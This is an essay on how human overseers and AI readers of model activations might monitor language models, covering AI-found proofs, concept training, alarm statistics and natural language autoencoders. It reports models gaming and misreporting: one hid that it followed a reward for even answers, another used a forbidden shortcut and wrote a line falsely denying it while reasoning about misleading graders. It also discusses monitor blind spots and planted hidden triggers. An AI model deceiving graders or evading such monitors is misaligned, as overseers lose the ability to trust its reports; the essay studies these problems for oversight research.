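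OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of them. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture for years, but she found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one central component of the proof guaranteed, Astra pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper.

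This is a small example of someone learning from a model through conversation, although Astra was explaining a text and not its own activations. Moshkovitz could already identify the new element as a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the two codes she would have expected. She also suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist. Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026) lists a 30 October talk by her on the proof, so she had evidently made progress within a few weeks.

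The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a clearer success. The conjecture is about polynomials that take many yes-or-no variables as input and output a value between 0 and 1. A polynomial has degree at most d if no term multiplies more than d variables together. A variable's influence is roughly how much the output changes on average when that variable flips. The conjecture is that if the output varies substantially, at least one variable's influence must be above a bound that depends on d but not on the number of variables. The startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Claude model to prove this with a bound of roughly 1/d⁶.

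*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that experts had read and understood the proof by 8 November, a few days after the announcement. Four computer scientists had already written their own exposition, though Aaronson himself did not yet understand the proof of his own conjecture. Those who understood it quickly were specialists, some of whom had built their research around the problem and proved special cases. This fits Vygotsky's idea, because the proof was only slightly beyond what they knew. Some may also have had a head start, since the company had told Aaronson about the result several weeks before announcing it.

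The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how closely the prime numbers follow a simple statistical pattern, is much harder to absorb. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Landymore (2026) notes in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he published no paper explaining the argument in words. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked the Lean proof by computer the next day and found no errors. He also began writing a guide for human readers, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November.

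Rubinstein describes the guide in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He wrote it with the help of three AI systems, in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and a main inequality, which is an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright. A reader can follow the argument from the 13 hypotheses to the Riemann hypothesis, but has to rely on Lean for the truth of the 13.

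*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three steps. The first shows that certain sums over primes stay below a limit throughout long ranges of numbers. The second shows that a zero of the zeta function in the wrong place would push the sums over that limit. The third uses a known symmetry to put all the relevant zeros on a single line. The second and third steps are well understood. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which uses chains of about √x "theta lifts" for sums up to x, so sums up to a million would need a chain of about 1,000. Theta lifts are an established way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another, but using so many in a row is new.

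The proof's original length was a poor guide to how hard its ideas are. Alpöge has said that he made no effort to keep it short and that most of it is probably unnecessary. A version of 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, appeared on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks. It is far more practical to study, although short proofs can also be hard to understand.

Yates's *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The comparison also fits what people have understood so far, since players could explain move 37 afterwards without knowing where else a move like it would work. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argues that people will be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them themselves, which he expects to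 take years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, also requires that mathematicians understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Mathematicians want to understand it, and hundreds of people crowded into a lecture on it in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths's *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

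Kim and colleagues' prediction test could help measure their progress. An examiner could weaken one assumption in the proof, ask a mathematician which step would fail first, and check the answer with Lean. Someone who had only memorised the outline would do badly. But even a perfect score would show only that the mathematician understood the proof, not how Claude found it, because the Lean files don't record whatever patterns in Claude's activations made a chain of √x theta lifts seem worth trying.

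### When a familiar word replaces the concept

Words help people understand something new by connecting it to what they already know, but that connection can also mislead them. Someone who learns the image network's dimension for animals, cages and mesh as "animal" will feel that she understands it and make mistakes where the machine's concept differs from hers. Hewitt and colleagues hope that an invented word will remind people to expect differences. It probably will at first, but people will want to know what the word means, and any short answer will bring back the familiar concepts.

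This does little harm in mathematics because Lean can check whether a translated argument still works. Rubinstein can use classical language and mark exactly where his account is incomplete. An explanation of a concept vector needs a similar check against concept scores, because plausible wording doesn't show that the explanation is correct.

The risk is greatest for a concept that depends on a thousand interacting conditions, because any description short enough to remember must leave most of them out. People may learn more of such a concept by practicing on examples.

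An experiment could test whether describing a machine-only concept in words helps or hinders people learning to perceive it. One group would read a description of the concept, a second would study prototypes, and a third would do both in the same total time. All three would then judge lookalikes that the description and the concept score classify differently. If the third group did worse than the second, the description would have displaced part of what the examples taught. If it did better, and kept its lead when the lookalikes appeared only briefly, the words would have helped people learn to perceive the concept.

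## What trained perception could give an overseer

An overseer who has learned to perceive one machine-only concept still can't perceive most of the concepts her model uses, and the harm may come from one of those. She also needs to know that she is perceiving what the model computes, not something that resembles it. The cases that matter may be rare, and her skill has to keep working on models that replace the one she trained on.

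No single person could learn everything in a model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on one component of Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta. At an hour of practice per feature, learning them all would take about 65 years of full-time work. Which features the autoencoder finds also depends on chance. When Paulo and Belrose repeated the training from a different random starting point, only 30% of the features were the same.

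Some features are safer to teach than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. The features that almost always reappeared accounted for most of the features' contribution to predicting the next word. Those that almost never did mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. It makes sense to teach the stable features first, but they were also active more than twice as often, so teaching them first could leave out something rare and important.

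### Learning a lookalike

Suppose researchers have a concept vector that they think represents a model's suspicion that someone is testing it. They give an overseer 100 conversations to practise on. The model tends to get suspicious when questions look like an exam, so the overseer can nearly always tell from the format whether it is suspicious.

| Practice conversations | Exam-style format | Ordinary format |
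|---|---|---|
| High concept score | 48 | 2 |
| Low concept score | 2 | 48 |

An overseer who looks only at the format gets 96 of these right. In a test with 25 conversations of each kind, she would get 50 out of 100, no better than guessing. Testing her at speed or with a second task would not reveal that she relies on the format, because she recognises it at a glance.

Researchers can make the same mistake about the vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses an internal state that an AI tool describes as the model's belief that it is being tested. The state changes as expected when researchers make a situation more or less like a test. But a state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. An overseer could therefore predict the concept scores perfectly and still be wrong about what the model represents.

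### Testing what the overseer has learned

A sound test uses new conversations, with equal numbers of all four kinds in the table. The right answers come from the concept scores, as in the prediction test that Kim and colleagues propose. A control group should practise for as long, with the same feedback, on randomly chosen conversations. If the control group improves as much, the trainees have learned something general about the task. The grandmaster study could not rule out this possibility.

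The concept needs a control too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features held close to their random starting values scored 0.88 for how well an AI could describe them, compared with 0.90 for fully trained features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similarly small differences when the language model itself had random weights. A feature can therefore be easy to describe, and perhaps easy for people to learn, even if the model didn't learn it in training.

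Finally, researchers should change the concept inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then built a vector for the difference between "even is rewarded" and "even is penalised" and added it to the model's activations. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did. The result is fragile, since small changes to the prompt also altered the model's answers, but a random vector is the right comparison. An overseer who understands the concept should be able to predict which answers such a change will affect.

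*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in a similar way by editing prompts. In one case, the language model Gemma misread what a short piece of code would do in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. They collected many such experiments and asked another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict from the original conversation whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could use one of three tools that read the model's activations. The tools changed its answers, but misleading changes offset the useful ones, so none of the tools made its predictions more accurate.

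Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. A test of trained overseers should therefore record how sure they are as well as how often they are right.

### Alarms about rare events

After training, Hegdé's volunteers performed at the level of someone who detects 75% of cancers and correctly clears 75% of mammograms without cancer. Suppose an overseer becomes equally good at noticing a dangerous pattern found in 1% of conversations. Among 10,000 conversations, 100 contain the pattern, and she catches 75 of them. She also raises false alarms on 2,475 of the other 9,900. Only 75 of her 2,550 alarms, or about 3%, are correct.

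Her alarms still narrow the search, since she flags about a quarter of the conversations and these contain three-quarters of the cases. But somebody has to investigate 34 alarms for each real case. She may also miss more cases than her training scores suggest. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

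Combining several judgements can help a great deal if the errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake on a case doesn't make another's more likely.

| Who has to raise the alarm | Cases caught | False alarms among harmless conversations | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 75% | 25% | 3% |
| At least 3 of 5 judges | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| All 5 judges | 24% | 0.1% | 71% |
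| At least 8 of 15 judges | 98% | 1.7% | 36% |
| At least 13 of 25 judges | 99.7% | 0.3% | 75% |

The same figures would apply to one person looking repeatedly if her errors were independent, but that is much less likely. A second look helps if she was distracted or saw the conversation too briefly. If her error comes from having learned to look for exam-style formatting, a second look is unlikely to correct it, because the formatting will still be there.

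Other judges who trained on the same examples probably share her weakness. If they all mistake some lookalike for the concept in 5% of harmless conversations, only 17% of their alarms will be right, even if they make no other mistakes. Teachers could reduce this problem by giving each judge different examples and lookalikes, and by having them answer without conferring. The two pathologists who learned to spot tumour cells next to fat had trained together, which probably helped them agree but also made them more likely to make the same mistakes.

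### When the model changes

The north belt took six or seven weeks of daily use to produce its effects. Anthropic alone released at least four models between February and August 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. An overseer who needed seven weeks of training for each model would barely have finished with one before the next was released.

How much an overseer has to relearn for a new model depends on how similar the two models are inside. If they represent concepts in the same arrangement but with different coordinates, a rotation can translate between them. Suppose "dog" is (3, 1) in the first model and (−1, 3) in the second, so that a quarter turn takes one to the other. If the same turn takes "cat" from (2, 2) in the first model to its position in the second, (−2, 2), then a rotation found using only "dog" also works for "cat".

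Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tried this with 17 language models from five families. For each word, they computed the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They used 6,000 words to find a rotation that maps one model's directions onto another's, then tested it on 300 other words. Pushing a model towards "dog" should have side effects on other words, such as raising the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". At the middle layers, the side effects of a translated direction correlated at 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own direction. The best linear translation, which can stretch and skew as well as rotate, reached 0.85.

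Earlier results are more mixed. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors from smaller Llama 3 models mostly had the expected effects in a larger one. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), translated vectors could make a model answer in some languages but not others, and they worked less well for instructions about format. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found that translated vectors usually steered a model less well than vectors computed in the model itself.

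It is unclear whether any of this applies to machine-only concepts. Murphy and Brostow's test used single English words, which stand for concepts that people already have. A rotation based on words can only carry the part of a vector that some combination of those words' directions can express, so it could lose the part of a machine's concept that has no human counterpart. Researchers could check by translating a machine-only concept vector from one model to the other and comparing the two models' scores on the same cases.

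If the scores match, an overseer who learned the concept from conversations or chess positions can probably keep using her skill after a short test. If she learned to hear the model's activations, engineers also have to convert the new model's signals. Where the scores differ, the cases that differ most would make good refresher material.

### Training models to see more as people do

Developers can also make a model's representations more human, instead of teaching people the model's concepts. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this with image networks in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They adjusted one network's representations to predict which of three objects people would choose as the odd one out. Its predictions were right 61.7% of the time. Because people don't always agree, even a perfect model could reach only about 67%.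 The researchers then used this network to pick the odd one out in a huge number of new sets of three pictures, and trained other networks to reproduce its choices.

Before this training, one network placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed the lizards near other animals. The researchers also collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. On sets of three from broadly different categories, the original networks matched the majority choice 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. The retrained networks matched it 66% to 69% of the time, more often than individual people did (62%).

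Retraining often made the networks better at other tasks too. When they had only one labelled picture of each category to learn from, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. So networks can gain more human representations without losing ability, at least for everyday pictures.

This approach could make a model easier to oversee, but partly by changing the concepts there are to learn. Grouping lizards with plants by texture is a mistake by human standards, but the same sensitivity to texture might help a network find a tumour. Training on human judgements could weaken such a concept, or leave it intact but no longer affecting which pictures the network treats as similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgement is flawed and that perfect agreement with it may not be desirable. Human-like representations may be most useful in a teacher. Sucholutsky and colleagues found an advantage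 for well-aligned teachers, so a retrained network might choose better examples for teaching a concept from the original network.

### Letting other models read the activations

AI systems can also describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two language models together, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations for one token and writes a description in English. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain much of the information in the activations. The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

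Anthropic has used these systems, called natural language autoencoders, to check models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoders' descriptions showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered, which led researchers to faulty training data. In another case, Mythos Preview used a forbidden programming shortcut and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The descriptions indicated that it was thinking about how to mislead whoever graded the work.

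In 10 of 16 sets of tests, the same method flagged more than 5% of conversations for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In seven of those ten sets, the model never mentioned such a suspicion. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. Such lookalikes could also fool a human overseer. If the true false-alarm rate is 4% and 1% of conversations contain a real suspicion, only one in five alarms would be correct, even if the method caught every case.

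The descriptions can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated judge picked the true description of an activation over a description of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. It picked the true one only 56–64% of the time when the alternative was a fluent version with one to four false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training, descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also include more unsupported details.

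Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in the descriptions by briefly rewarding true ones at the end of training. When they rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that longer training made the descriptions less useful for some tasks, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Information that helps an auditor may not help reconstruct the activations, so training can remove it from the descriptions.

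Another kind of reader, an activation oracle, answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. But a question can suggest an answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their oracles confidently invented explanations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studies whether agreement among an oracle's repeated answers can be used to estimate the probability that they are right. Checking for agreement can expose random errors, but an oracle with a blind spot may give the same wrong answer every time.

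Despite their faults, these readers are much better suited than people to covering a whole model and keeping up with new ones. Training an oracle took 10 hours on a single specialised chip for a small model and 90 for a larger one. Oracles also worked on fine-tuned versions of a model without retraining. Autoencoders take more computation to use because they write about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so reading every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. A person is far slower still, taking a minute per token by the earlier calculation.

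### What a trained person could add

The best argument for training people as well as using an AI reader is that they may make different mistakes. Suppose an AI reader catches 75% of dangerous conversations and raises false alarms on 4% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 conversations, 100 of which are dangerous, it raises 471 alarms, and 75 of them (16%) are correct. An overseer with 75% sensitivity and specificity checks only those 471. If her errors are independent of the reader's, she confirms about 56 real cases and 99 false ones, so 36% of the confirmed alarms are correct. She also dismisses 19 real cases. If she and the reader tend to mistake the same harmless conversations for dangerous ones, her check adds little.

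There is some reason to expect a trained person's errors to differ from those of a natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder starts as two copies of the model under study, so it may share that model's blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to describe some of what it represents, such as the hidden trigger for a behaviour that someone has planted in it. A person who has learned a concept from examples doesn't depend on the model's ability to describe it, but she is only partly independent of the model because researchers used a concept vector to choose her examples. Training her on cases chosen by what the model did, instead of by its activations, would make her more independent.

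People might also notice things that nobody thought to ask about. This advantage is less distinctive than it used to be, since an autoencoder describes activations without being asked a question. It can bring up something unexpected, such as Opus 4.6 taking an English-speaking user for a Russian. But it has to use English words, and there may be no words for a machine-only concept. A radiologist can sense at a glance that a mammogram is abnormal, and an overseer who had spent months with displays of a model's activations might similarly feel that one looked odd. No study has tested whether overseers can do this.

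An overseer's impression that a case looks odd would be hard to act on, because she couldn't show anyone else what she saw. But she could mark the odd cases, and researchers could search for a concept vector that separates them from the rest. If the vector also picked out new cases she marked, and changing it altered the model's behaviour, a computer could monitor for the pattern from then on.
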